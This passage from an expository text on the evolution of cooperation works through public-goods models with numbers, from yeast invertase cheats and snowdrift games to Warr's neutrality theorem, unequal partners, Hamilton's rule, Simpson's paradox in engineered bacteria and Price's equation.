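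Sanchez and Gore followed 60 cultures with different starting densities and shares of cooperators, diluting each one 667-fold every day. Some spiralled towards a stable mixture with only 8.6% cooperators. Others started with too few cells and died out even as their share of cooperators rose, so a rising share does not always mean that a population is recovering.

At first sight, the cheats did little harm. The stable mixture had about 58,000 cells per microlitre, compared with 60,000 in cultures of cooperators alone. But it contained only a twelfth as many cooperators, and this made it fragile, as these tests showed:

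| Change in daily dilution | Cooperators alone: cultures surviving | Stable mixtures: cultures surviving |
|---|---|---|
| From 667-fold to 32,000-fold for one day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold, suddenly and permanently | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold, with ten days at 1,333-fold in between | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

After the 32,000-fold dilution, a culture of cooperators alone still had about two cooperators per microlitre, but a mixed culture had only about one per six microlitres, too few to release the glucose the population needed. As in a threshold game, a population above its tipping point can look healthy until a shock pushes it below that point. When conditions worsened in two steps, the mixed cultures had time to adjust between them.

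Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution, though they expect changes in temperature, acidity or sugar to have similar effects. Density also matters in other forms of cooperation. In a related yeast, cooperators form clusters that sink, and cheats benefit by attaching to them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) reports that the cheats do well in dense populations, where they often meet clusters, but find few clusters to exploit when cells are sparse.

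### When mixtures outgrow pure cooperators

In Sanchez and Gore's cultures, cheats slightly reduced the size of the population. But when MacLean and colleagues grew producers and cheats in different proportions on plates of sucrose jelly and counted the cells after the sugar had run out, the largest populations came from mixtures. They argue that if adding producers makes everyone worse off, it is hard to regard making invertase as cooperation.

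In their explanation, cells waste glucose when nearly all of them are producers, because it rises to a short, high peak and they burn it quickly and inefficiently. Replacing some producers with cheats makes the peak lower and longer, so the same sucrose supports more cells. Producers also keep making invertase after the sucrose has gone, because they respond to glucose instead of sucrose. Finally, incomplete mixing exposes producers to more of the peak than it does cheats.

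In MacLean and colleagues' computer model, removing any one of these three features made a population of only producers the most productive again. They confirmed two of these predictions in experiments. Mixtures lost their advantage at a very low sucrose concentration, where cells waste little sugar, and in well-shaken liquid. *Harbouring public good mutants within a pathogen population* (2016) reports a similar effect in the fungus that causes rice blast, where mixtures of invertase producers and cheats can be both fitter and more harmful to the plant.

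The retained share still explains why the two types coexist. Each type also did better when rare in MacLean and colleagues' experiments, where the estimated equilibrium was 38% producers when the types were well mixed and 46% when they were more separate. The assumption that more cooperators always mean more growth, however, does not hold. Archetti and Scheuring pointed out that diminishing returns can produce a peak below full cooperation, but in Gore and colleagues' formula this requires a cost above 0.15. The measured cost is far lower, about 4%, so the waste of sugar and enzyme is needed to explain the result. Individual and group interests still conflict, because the mixture that selection produces is not the one that yields the most cells.

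### No cheats among wild yeast

Laboratory cheats are strains from which researchers have deleted a gene. Biologists used to cite natural strains without working invertase genes as evidence that cheating also occurs in the wild. MacLean and colleagues put the share of such strains at about 10%. But most of the strains in the survey behind this idea came from places such as wineries and olive-processing sites.

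Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, tested 110 strains from natural habitats. Eighty belonged to *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a wild relative of baker's yeast that lives on oak and maple trees. All 110 made more invertase than the standard laboratory "cooperator". If a tenth of wild strains were cheats, a random sample of this size would almost certainly have included some.

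Only three strains had extra copies of the invertase gene, and all three came from palm nectar, which is rich in sucrose. Bozdag and Greig conclude that differences in the sugar supply explain the natural variation better than conflict between cooperators and cheats does. They are cautious because the three strains are close relatives and may simply have inherited the copies from a common ancestor.

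The survey is consistent with the model's mechanism, which laboratory cultures have confirmed, but it removes the main evidence that wild yeast lives in the mixtures the model predicts. Wild populations may be too sparse for cheats to prosper, or conditional producers may leave cheats little to gain. Free-riding could also take a subtler form. Strains with a single copy of the gene differ considerably in how much invertase they make, and those that make little may exploit those that make more.

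Bozdag and Greig propose testing the explanations by sampling many strains from two natural habitats, one rich in sucrose and one poor. If yeast has adapted to the sugar supply, each habitat should have its own characteristic invertase genes. If cheating maintains the variation, strains should differ more within the sucrose-rich habitat than within the poor one, because there is more to exploit. When they wrote, no one had sampled two such habitats thoroughly enough.

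## Unequal costs, unequal benefits and who ends up paying

In each game so far, every contributor has had the same cost, c. When several people shovel snow or clean a shared kitchen, however, each does less of the work. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2008) studies a snowdrift game in which contributors split the cost. One contributor is enough to give all N members the benefit b, and if i members contribute, each contributor's cost is c/i. The radio station worth 200 each to Bob and Sally is the two-player case.

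A member who switches to cooperation gains b − c if nobody else contributes and loses c/(j+1) if j others do. The gains therefore have the signs + − − … −, and there is one stable mixture. Averaged over random groups, the two types do equally well when

Nx(1−x)^(N−1) = (c/b)[1 − (1−x)^N].

The left side is the chance that a group has exactly one contributor, and the bracket on the right is the chance that it has at least one. So at the stable mixture, a lone contributor pays the whole cost in a fraction c/b of the groups that get the good. With c/b = 0.2, the results compare with those of the volunteer's dilemma as follows:

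| Group size | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators, if each pays c** | 80% | 33% | 16% | 1.6% |
| **Cooperators, if they split c** | 89% | 46% | 25% | 2.6% |
| **Average contributors per group, if they split c** | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| **Nobody contributes, if each pays c** | 4% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| **Nobody contributes, if they split c** | 1% | 4% | 6% | 7% |

Splitting the cost makes failure rarer, but the fraction of cooperators still falls roughly as 1/N in large groups. A contribution is needed only when nobody else contributes, and then the contributor bears the full cost. If the average number of contributors kept rising with group size, the chance of being the only contributor would shrink much faster than each contributor's share of the cost. The average number of contributors therefore levels off as groups grow, here at about 2.7.

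Zheng and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the fraction of cooperators in large groups, x = 2(1 − c/b)/[(N−1)(2 − c/b)]. It correctly falls as 1/N, but for a group of 100 it gives 0.9% cooperators instead of 2.6%, because it assumes that groups average far fewer than one contributor.

### Privileged groups and the "exploitation" of the great

Members of real groups rarely value a good equally. In Olson's *privileged* groups, at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole good alone. Suppose that a radio station costs 150 and is worth 200 to one person and 100 to each of two others. The first person will pay for it and gain 50. Neither of the others would pay alone, so it is clear who has to act, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma among equals. But the two who pay nothing gain 100 each, twice as much as the person who pays.

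Olson described this pattern as a systematic tendency for "exploitation" of the great by the small. It can be just as strong when people choose how much of a good to buy. Suppose each unit costs 1, and G units are worth 4√G to Ann and 3√G to Ben. Alone, Ann would buy 4 units and Ben would buy 2.25. Since Ann's 4 units are more than Ben would have bought, he buys none. Ann's net gain is 8 − 4 = 4, while Ben's is 6. The efficient amount is 12.25 units, and both would want more than 4 if they could share the cost.

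Nobody forces Ann to pay, and she would lose by buying less, so "exploitation" is a loose term. Economists have tested Olson's claim on military alliances such as NATO. Ben's complete free-riding depends on the assumption that a person's wealth does not affect how much of the good they want. If richer people want more of it, both may contribute.

### Why redistributing wealth can leave everything unchanged

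Suppose two people have a total wealth of 120, and each divides their own wealth between private consumption, y, and contributions to a public good. Each person's utility is y × G, where G is the total of both contributions. Moving a small amount from private consumption to the public good increases this product as long as y is larger than G, so a contributor gives until y = G. If both contribute, each person's private consumption equals G. These three equal amounts add up to 120, so each is 40.

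| Wealth | Contributions | Public good | Private consumption | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 40 | 40 and 40 | 1,600 each |
| 70 and 50 | 30 and 10 | 40 | 40 and 40 | 1,600 each |
| 80 and 40 | 40 and 0 | 40 | 40 and 40 | 1,600 each |
| 90 and 30 | 45 and 0 | 45 | 45 and 30 | 2,025 and 1,350 |
| 60 and 60, if each agrees to give 30 | 30 and 30 | 60 | 30 and 30 | 1,800 each |

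While both people contribute, moving 10 from one to the other changes only how much each pays. The person who receives 10 gives 10 more, and the person who loses 10 gives 10 less. Once the poorer person has less than 40, they contribute nothing and so cannot cut their contribution. If the richer person has 90, they split it equally between private consumption and the public good, which rises to 45. That is still below the efficient total of 60, because the richer person ignores the benefit to the other.

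Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that this neutrality holds in general. At given prices, the first-order conditions determine each contributor's private consumption from the total supply of the public good. Adding up everyone's budgets then gives an equation with total income but no individual incomes, so the distribution of income cannot affect the total supply.

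The proof does not require people to have the same tastes. If the second person's utility were y² × G, that person would contribute until y = 2G, and the total would be 30 whether the two people's wealth was 50 and 70 or 40 and 80.

The theorem also assumes that there is a single public good, that prices stay the same, and that people take one another's contributions as given. They care how much of the good there is but not who paid for it. Everyone whose wealth changes must have been contributing, and nobody may lose more than they were contributing. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger redistributions change who contributes and therefore how much of the good is supplied, as happens at 90 and 30.

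The same reasoning applies to taxes. If the government takes 10 from each of two people who have 60 each and spends the 20 on the good, each cuts their own contribution from 20 to 10, and the total stays at 40. Taxes larger than the voluntary contributions raise the total. If the government takes 30 from each, neither contributes voluntarily, and the total rises to the efficient level of 60.

### When inequality raises the supply

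de Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997), in *In praise of inequality*, showed that people with the same tastes end up with equal utility if they all contribute, however unequal their incomes are. They also proved that enough inequality to leave only the rich contributing can raise social welfare. In the example, moving from 60 and 60 to 90 and 30 raises the sum of the two utilities from 3,200 to 3,375. But the poorer person's utility falls by 250, so whether this counts as an improvement depends on how one weighs one person's gain against another's loss.

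People who do not contribute to a public good can sometimes gain even when they transfer income to people who do. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) describe this result, which is Cornes and Sandler's, in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Suppose that one person has 90 and four others have 30 each. Only the rich person contributes, and the public good is 45. If each of the others hands over 1, the rich person has 94 and contributes 47. Each poorer person's utility, which is private consumption times the public good, rises from 30 × 45 = 1,350 to 29 × 47 = 1,363.

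The transfer has its own free-rider problem. If only one poorer person handed over 1, the public good would rise by only 0.5 and that person's utility would fall to about 1,320. All four need to act together. If there were only three poorer people, each would lose slightly even if all of them paid.

### Giving for its own sake

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory test of Warr's theorem, in which the experimenters redistributed income within groups without warning. As the theorem predicts, the total supply of the public good did not change significantly, whether the redistribution made incomes more or less equal. But individuals changed their contributions by less than the theorem predicts.

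One reason people adjust too little may be that they enjoy giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, called this enjoyment "warm glow" and regarded the standard model's predictions as extreme and implausible. A person who feels it gets something from their own gift that they would not get from another person's gift of the same size.

The two-person example shows how this breaks the theorem. Let the first person's utility still be y × G, and let the second person's be y × G × g, where g is the second person's own gift. With incomes of 60 each, the public good is now 49.2. Moving 10 from the second person to the first raises it to 50.4, and moving 10 the other way lowers it to 48.2. The second person gets some private pleasure from giving, and so changes the gift by less than the change in income.

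This agrees with Andreoni's general result that moving income from less altruistic to more altruistic people increases the supply of the public good. "More altruistic" here means caring more about the total relative to the warm glow, so a more altruistic person doesn't necessarily give more. In the example, the second person gives more at equal wealth. Andreoni also found that government spending replaces only part of private giving. However, Faias and Moreno-García (2025) show that neutrality can still hold with warm glow in a model with several private goods.

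### High rank, high effort and low fitness

In the example with a common taste for y × G, every contributor keeps 40 and gives the rest of their wealth to the public good. *A general model of the public goods dilemma* (Frank, 2010) derives a similar pattern for natural selection. When individuals differ in resources, selfish behaviour leads those with more to contribute their surplus, while those with less contribute little. Frank adds that selection favours contribution more strongly when a group cannot succeed at all without the public good than when it would do fairly well anyway.

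Competition between groups can make this division more extreme. *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict* (Gavrilets and Fortunato, 2014) models many groups that fight over resources. A group's chance of surviving to leave offspring is proportional to the total effort of its members. Members share the reward according to rank, and each member's effort reduces its own fertility.

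With two members per group, let an individual's fertility be 1, plus its share of a reward of 2, minus its effort. The model's equations then give these stable outcomes:

| Division of the reward | 50:50 | 70:30 | 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort of the higher-ranking member** | 1 | 1.8 | 2.35 |
| **Effort of the lower-ranking member** | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Higher-ranking member's share of the group's offspring** | 50% | 30% | 27% |

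When the reward is split 70:30, the higher-ranking member receives 1.4 but spends 1.8 on effort, so its fertility is 0.6. Its partner receives 0.6 and spends 0.2, so it has a fertility of 1.4 and leaves more offspring despite its smaller share.

Selection nevertheless maintains this effort. If the higher-ranking member cut its effort from 1.8 to 1.5, its share of the group's offspring would rise from 30% to about 35%, but the group's chance of surviving would fall by 15%, and the member's overall fitness would be slightly lower. Ranks are assigned at random in each generation, and the genes specify how much effort to make at each rank. A gene for high effort in top-ranked members therefore competes with genes for less effort in the top-ranked members of other groups. Gavrilets and Fortunato stress that the behaviour only looks altruistic.

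If all members contribute, the group's total effort does not depend on how they divide the reward. If the division is so unequal that low-ranking members stop contributing, the total rises, because the others more than make up for them. Similar results hold when members share the reward equally but differ in strength or in the cost of effort. Stronger members, or those with lower costs, then contribute more and may leave fewer offspring than their group-mates.

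Gavrilets and Fortunato cite studies in which high-ranking animals took a larger part in conflicts with neighbours. High-ranking male chimpanzees, for example, travel further towards the edge of their territory on border patrols. These observations support the prediction that high-ranking individuals put in more effort, but not the more surprising one that they have lower fitness as a result. Better evidence for the second prediction comes from the Waorani of Ecuador, whose most aggressive warriors had lower reproductive success than other men. High rank can also bring food and mates unrelated to conflict between groups, so its overall effect on fitness may still be positive.

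The model implies that unequal groups should fight harder than equal ones. But it leaves out norms, institutions and punishment, which can reduce free-riding in more equal groups. Early eighteenth-century pirates formed effective crews even though the captain received only twice an ordinary sailor's share.

### When the smallest effort decides

The burden can fall on the rich or the strong only if their efforts can replace those of others. If each household builds one section of the village fence against tigers, the tigers will get in at the lowest point, so raising one section above the rest achieves nothing. Economists call such a fence a *weakest-link* good. As in threshold games that need every member to contribute, nobody can free-ride. But no household has a reason to build higher than its neighbours, so a low fence can be as stable an equilibrium as a high one.

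For the two people with utility y × G, inequality has the opposite effect when G is the smaller of their two contributions. A person whose partner will match any contribution does best by giving half their wealth. If each person has 60, the best stable outcome is G = 30. If one has 90 and the other has 30, it is only G = 15, because the poorer person will give no more than that.

The richer person can then gain by giving money to the poorer one. If the gift is 10, their wealth becomes 80 and 40, and both contribute 20. The richer person's utility rises from 75 × 15 = 1,125 to 60 × 20 = 1,200, and the poorer person's rises from 225 to 400. When contributions add up, the same gift has no effect if both people are contributing.

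Many goods lie between these extremes. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, combine the members' efforts, a₁ to a_N, into a public good

G = [(a₁^(1−σ) + … + a_N^(1−σ))/N]^(1/(1−σ)).

The number σ measures complementarity, or how much each member's effort makes the others' more useful. At σ = 0, the formula gives the average effort, and as σ grows, it approaches the smallest effort. For example, efforts of 4 and 16 produce 10 at σ = 0, 6.4 at σ = 2 and close to 4 when σ is very large.

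### Types that care differently about others

Cheikbossian and Peña used this formula to study how concern for other people evolves. Each person maximises their own payoff plus λ times the payoffs of the others in the group. λ is positive for benevolent people, zero for selfish people and negative for people who would accept a lower payoff to make others worse off. People know one another's λ and play the resulting Nash equilibrium. Values of λ that bring higher payoffs, counting only a person's own benefits and costs, then spread by imitation.

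If the benefit to each person is √G and each unit of effort costs 1, gradual evolution in groups of N leads towards

λ = (σ − 0.5)/(N/2 + σ − 0.5).

The value at which λ settles is positive if σ is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. In pairs with σ = 0.7, λ settles at 0.17, and contributions are 36% higher than between selfish people. With σ = 0.3, it settles at −0.25, and contributions are 44% lower.

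The difference comes from how partners respond. When efforts complement each other, someone known to be benevolent works harder, which gives their partner reason to do the same. When efforts are close substitutes, someone known to be unhelpful works less, and their partner makes up part of the shortfall. Motro's recognisable defectors can benefit in a similar way when returns diminish.

If efforts are close enough substitutes, the population does not settle on one value of λ. In simulated populations of 5,000 playing in pairs with σ = 0.1, λ first fell towards −0.67 and then split into clusters. Near −0.67, people who cared slightly more about others and people who cared slightly less both did better than the majority. Populations playing in pairs split when σ is below about 0.19, and those playing in groups of four split when it is below about 0.14. Splitting is less likely in larger groups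 because one person's attitude has less effect on what the others do. This weaker effect also brings λ closer to zero.

This may be how lasting differences between generous and ungenerous people begin, since the population starts with everyone nearly alike. But the results depend on people seeing one another's motives clearly, because partners would not work harder to compensate for an unhelpful person if nobody could recognise one. Cheikbossian and Peña also could not determine mathematically what happens after a split, so they don't know how long the types would coexist.

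### Unequal partners who meet repeatedly

Repeated meetings can make contributing worthwhile even in a linear game with a marginal return below 1, because members can stop contributing if someone else stops. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Social dilemmas among unequals* when this threat is strong enough to sustain contributions among people who differ in both wealth and productivity.

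In each round, member i chooses how much of an endowment e_i to contribute. The game is linear, but each member's contribution has its own multiplication factor, the member's productivity r_i. Another round follows with probability δ. Suppose that everyone contributes everything until somebody holds back, after which nobody contributes again. Holding back gains member i the amount (1 − r_i/N)e_i in the present round but costs it the others' later contributions. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if, for every member with an endowment,

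(δ/N) × (sum of r_j e_j over the other members) ≥ (1 − r_i/N)e_i.

No other strategy can sustain full cooperation when this condition fails. Extreme inequality always prevents full cooperation, because a member with a very large endowment gains a lot by holding back and loses little when the others retaliate.

Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations with pairs of people online. When productivities differed, they were 1.9 and 1.3, and otherwise both were 1.6. When endowments differed, one was three times the other. The condition gives these results:

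| Combination | Lowest δ that sustains full cooperation | Group's gain if all contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 0.25 | 60% |
| Unequal endowments only | 0.75 | 60% |
| Unequal productivities only | 0.37 | 60% |
| More productive person has more (aligned) | 0.23 | 75% |
| Less productive person has more (misaligned) | Impossible | 45% |

With equal endowments, the less productive person is more tempted to hold back, since each unit they contribute returns only 0.65 to them. Shifting some of their endowment to their partner reduces this temptation and gives the partner more to withhold in retaliation. For these productivities, full cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive person has about 2.2 times as much as the other. Moderate inequality can therefore support cooperation better than equality does, if the more productive person has the extra wealth.

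In the experiment, aligned inequality produced the largest gains of the five combinations, and pairs with misaligned inequality contributed substantially less. Under aligned inequality, most people with the larger endowment matched the share their partner gave, although this meant giving three times as much. Under misaligned inequality, they often matched only the amount.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, a larger study of more than 1,600 students that also included groups of four. Aligned inequality again produced the largest gains in the linear game. In pairs, both people gave everything in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality and 18.3% under misaligned inequality.

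The advantage disappeared when the good required a minimum total contribution. In these threshold games, unequal endowments lowered the group's gains whether or not the richer person was more productive. Pairs with unequal endowments often gave too little or too much in the early rounds. The richer person may think it fair for both to give the same amount, while the poorer one may think the same proportion is fair. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* describes another threshold experiment and reports that unequal endowments were a greater obstacle than unequal productivities. It made little difference whether one person had two or three times as much as the other.

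These experiments only partly support the idea that the rich bear the cost. In the example of Warr's theorem, a person with 70 gives 43% of their wealth and a person with 50 gives 20%. But when Suchon and Théroude (2025) pooled data from 24 linear public goods experiments, the rich contributed a smaller share than the poor, and inequality reduced contributions overall. A linear game tests Warr's model only loosely, because each extra unit of the good is worth the same however much there already is. In Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's pairs, people with larger endowments usually gave more money but a smaller share. The exception was the threshold game with aligned inequality, where the richer person often paid for the good alone.

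## When cooperators are grouped with other cooperators

Most of the games so far have grouped individuals at random. In the linear game with five members, c = 1 and r = 3, each contribution gives the other four a total of 2.4. With random grouping, cooperators and defectors receive this 2.4 in proportion to their numbers. If enough of it goes to other cooperators, cooperation can spread without any other change to the game.

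Assortment, R, is the difference between a cooperator's chance of having a cooperator as a partner and a defector's chance. If a fraction x of a large population cooperates, the chance that a given partner cooperates is R + (1−R)x for a cooperator and (1−R)x for a defector. Groups are random when R = 0, and each type meets only its own kind when R = 1. Assortment can arise because relatives stay near their birthplace, because a few founders start each group, or because individuals choose their partners.

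### Hamilton's rule

A cooperator has on average R(N−1) more cooperating partners than a defector has, and each of them is worth rc/N to it. The difference between the two types' payoffs is therefore

W_C − W_D = (rc/N)[1 + R(N−1)] − c.

Cooperation takes over if (r/N)[1 + R(N−1)] is above 1. For groups of five with r = 3, R must be above 1/6.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton reached the same kind of condition in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if the benefit to others, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the cost to the helper. In the group of five, the others gain 2.4 and the cooperator loses a net 0.4, so relatedness must exceed 0.4/2.4, which is again 1/6. Relatedness is assortment that comes from shared ancestry. It is 1 between clones, 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins, so full siblings would cooperate in this game but first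 cousins would not.

The assortment required for cooperation depends on group size. Whether it rises or falls as groups grow depends on whether one member's use of the good leaves less for others. With r fixed at 3, as for food that members divide, R must exceed 0.17 in groups of five and 0.33 in groups of 100. With the marginal return fixed at 0.6, as for an alarm call, R must exceed 0.17 in groups of five but only 0.007 in groups of 100, because each contribution helps many more individuals. For a pure public good, large groups of slightly related individuals can therefore sustain cooperation more easily than small groups can.

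### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Assortment can make cooperators more common in a population even while their share of every group falls. Take two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and one with two. Let r = 3 and c = 1, and let each individual's number of offspring be 1 plus its payoff.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
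| **Offspring per cooperator** | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| **Offspring per defector** | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| **Total offspring** | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| **Cooperators before** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Cooperators after** | 74% | 9% | 51% |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Defectors have one more offspring than cooperators in each group, but most cooperators live in the group that grows fastest. Assortment here is 0.29, slightly above the threshold of 0.26 for groups of ten. If each group had started with five cooperators, the cooperators' share would have fallen to 38%.

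The gain does not last if the groups stay apart and keep growing under the same rules. The overall share of cooperators reaches 53% after the second round, because the more cooperative group makes up most of the population, but it falls to 51% after the third and 43% after the fourth. Defectors eventually take over each group. To preserve the cooperators' advantage, the population must mix and form new groups that again differ in their share of cooperators.

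Drawing ten individuals at random from the mixed population is not enough to favour cooperation, because a cooperator's partners are then no likelier to cooperate than a defector's. Cooperation can be favoured if groups grow from a few randomly chosen founders. If n founding cells multiply into a large group before the public good comes into play, two members descend from the same founder with a probability of about 1/n, so R is about 1/n. In large groups, cooperation is favoured roughly when R exceeds 1/r. With r = 3, groups with one or two founders therefore favour cooperation, and groups with four or more favour defection.

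### A test with engineered bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built two strains of *E. coli* to test this. Producers released a small molecule that switched on a gene for antibiotic resistance in any cell it entered. Non-producers responded to the molecule but did not make it. The researchers grew ten mixtures, ranging from about 10% to 95% producers, in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours.

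Non-producers multiplied faster within each mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew much more. When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten cultures, the overall share of producers was higher than at the start, by an average of 10.5 percentage points across 19 trials. The timing mattered because, if the cultures grew until they ran out of room, those with 20% and 80% producers would reach similar sizes and the effect would disappear.

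The researchers had set the proportions in those mixtures. In a further experiment, they left the proportions to chance by diluting a population so much that each of 288 cultures started from an average of two or three cells. After the cultures had grown in the antibiotic, the researchers pooled them and repeated the procedure. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% in five rounds.

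In wild bacteria, free-riding itself might have an effect similar to that of an experimenter diluting and pooling them. In the simulations of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, the spread of cheats makes the population shrink. The smaller groups that remain vary more in composition by chance, and some contain only cooperators. These cooperator-only groups grow and restore the population, after which cheats spread again. Yeast cultures that collapse under stress, as some of Sanchez and Gore's did, cannot recover this way if they form a single well-mixed group.

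### Relatives as competitors

Cooperators benefit from a productive group only if that group can send more offspring into the next generation. If each group of ten in the example above supplied half of the next generation regardless of its growth, the overall share of cooperators would fall from 50% to 41%. Relatives who stay together may therefore help one another and then compete for the same places.

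In 2004, a team at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath separated the effects of relatedness and the scale of competition, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Cooperators made its iron-scavenging siderophore and cheats did not. Each population started with equal numbers of both types and occupied 12 tubes. The team founded each tube with one clone for high relatedness or two for low relatedness. They made competition relatively global by mixing all the tubes before choosing the next founders, so that more productive tubes supplied more founders. They made it local by taking the same number of founders from each tube.

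The team ran four populations under each of the four combinations for six rounds, or about 42 bacterial generations. High relatedness and global competition both favoured cooperators, but their share rose significantly only when the two were combined. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local. This is expected, because if every tube holds a single clone and supplies the same number of founders, cooperators gain nothing from their tubes' extra growth. Together, relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the share of cooperators.

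### A fungus that can share its body

The cells of an animal are closely related because they all descend from one fertilised egg. Some biologists think this relatedness prevents cells from reproducing at the expense of the body. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen tested the idea with the fungus *Neurospora crassa* in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (2016). Its threads can fuse with those of neighbours to form one colony, in which nuclei from different spores compete to get into the next generation of spores.

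To create low relatedness, the researchers sowed an ordinary strain so densely that all the young colonies fused. To create high relatedness, they used a mutant that could not fuse, so each spore grew into a separate colony. They propagated eight lines under each condition for 31 transfers. Spore production fell in all eight low-relatedness lines, to about a third of its original level on average, but did not change significantly in the high-relatedness lines.

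Every low-relatedness line contained cheats that invested less in the growth of the colony. Grown alone, one cheat made about 64 times fewer spores than the ancestor, and another made about 7 times fewer. When fused with the ancestor, they did well, mainly by reducing its spore production. Cheats had no significant advantage over an ancestor they could not fuse with, so the result does not just reflect another difference between the two starting strains.

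Even some of the high-relatedness lines contained types with low spore production, perhaps because colonies can use enzymes that leak from their neighbours. Seven of the eight low-relatedness lines still contained both cooperators and cheats after 41 transfers. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) had predicted that, under strong selection, cheats do relatively worse when they are common if the population is structured or grows faster with more cooperators. Bastiaans and colleagues found this pattern in one of the two lines they examined. In the other, cheats did better than cooperators at every frequency tested and took over.

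### Who receives the good

Some goods reach only part of the group. Lions that hunt together may share the kill only with other hunters, while *Salmonella* cells that burst to release toxins benefit only the cells that do not burst. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2014) compared goods that reach everyone, only cooperators or only defectors.

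Their method extends the rule of counting sign changes in the gains from switching. They reduce R to allow for local competition, multiply it by the combined gain of an individual's partners, and add the result to the individual's own gain from contributing. In their model, each individual cooperates with some probability, and selection changes that probability in small steps. Probabilistic cooperation suits the bursting bacteria, since a gene that made every carrier burst would leave no survivors to carry it.

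Suppose that a contribution costs 1 and gives 0.6 to each recipient in a group of five, and that competition is global. The model then gives these outcomes:

| Who benefits | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | Defection takes over | Cooperation takes over | Cooperation takes over |
| **Only cooperators** | Tipping point at 17% | Tipping point at 11% | Tipping point at 8% |
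| **Only defectors** | Defection takes over | Stable at 6% cooperation | Stable at 29% cooperation |

If only cooperators benefit, free-riding is impossible, but a lone cooperator still loses 0.4. Relatedness cannot help cooperation get started, because there is no other cooperator to receive the benefit. If only defectors benefit, full cooperation is never stable, since nobody would be left to use the good. A group of clones gets its highest total payoff when its members burst with a probability of 29%.

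The relatedness required can also depend greatly on who benefits. In one of Peña and colleagues' examples with diminishing returns, some cooperation becomes stable at a relatedness (R) of about 0.13 if everyone benefits, 0.19 if only defectors do, and 0.70 if only cooperators do.

### Relatedness and curved benefits together

When a good reaches everyone in a group of N, relatedness R has the same effect as dividing the cost by 1 + R(N−1). This moves the equilibria without changing the shape of the returns. With r = 3 and each contribution worth half as much as the last (ω = 0.5), defection takes over in groups of five unrelated individuals, but at R = 0.5 the population settles at 27% cooperation. With increasing returns (ω = 1.5, r = 2), an R of 0.25 lowers the tipping point from 51% to 11%.

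New outcomes appear when the good benefits only some members. In one example, groups have ten members and only defectors benefit. The first contribution gives each defector 1, each further one gives 1.5 times as much as the last, and contributing costs 4.8. Unrelated individuals never contribute. At R = 0.5, cooperation dies out if it starts below about 7% and settles at about 27% if it starts above that, so the game has both a tipping point and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

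This happens because two effects oppose each other. Each contribution is worth more to a recipient when others contribute, which makes cooperation self-reinforcing at first. But as more members contribute, fewer are left to benefit, which eventually limits the spread of cooperation. In this example the combination occurs only if the cost is between 4.5 and about 5.0. Cooperation can start from nothing if the cost is lower, and cannot persist if it is higher. Peña and colleagues found the same pattern for goods that reach only cooperators, if returns diminish strongly enough. They suggest that group hunting often combines these features.

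### Are kin selection and group selection the same thing?

Biologists have two ways of explaining why the cooperators in the two groups of ten rose from 50% to 51%. In terms of kin selection, each contribution costs its maker a net 0.7 and gives the other nine members a total of 2.7. Multiplying 2.7 by the assortment of 0.29 gives 0.78, which exceeds the cost by 0.08. Cooperators therefore average 0.08 more offspring than defectors.

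Group selection divides the same change differently, with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, works through it with a similar pair of groups. If w is a group's growth and p its share of cooperators, then

(average w) × (overall change in p) = covariance of w and p + average of (w × change in p within the group).

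The covariance measures how much groups with more cooperators outgrow the others. Here it is 0.18, and the within-group term is −0.16. Their sum is 0.02, and dividing it by the average growth of 2 gives a rise of one percentage point. The kin-selection figure of 0.08 leads to the same rise because assortment is itself a measure of how much groups differ.

The remaining dispute is about which description identifies the causes. Kin selection has the advantage of generality. The model of Peña and colleagues covers populations with limited dispersal, groups that split and compete, and groups that regularly break up, and represents all these differences with a single number. Relatedness also yields predictions that biologists can check across species. In *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, Simonet and McNally (2021) found that relatedness predicts how many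 cooperative genes human gut bacteria carry.

Price's equation can also give a "group selection" term where no individual affects another. Suppose there is no public good, and one type has two offspring while the other has one. If one group of ten contains eight of the faster type and another contains two, the between-group covariance accounts for 36% of that type's increase, even though grouping has no effect on how many offspring anyone has.

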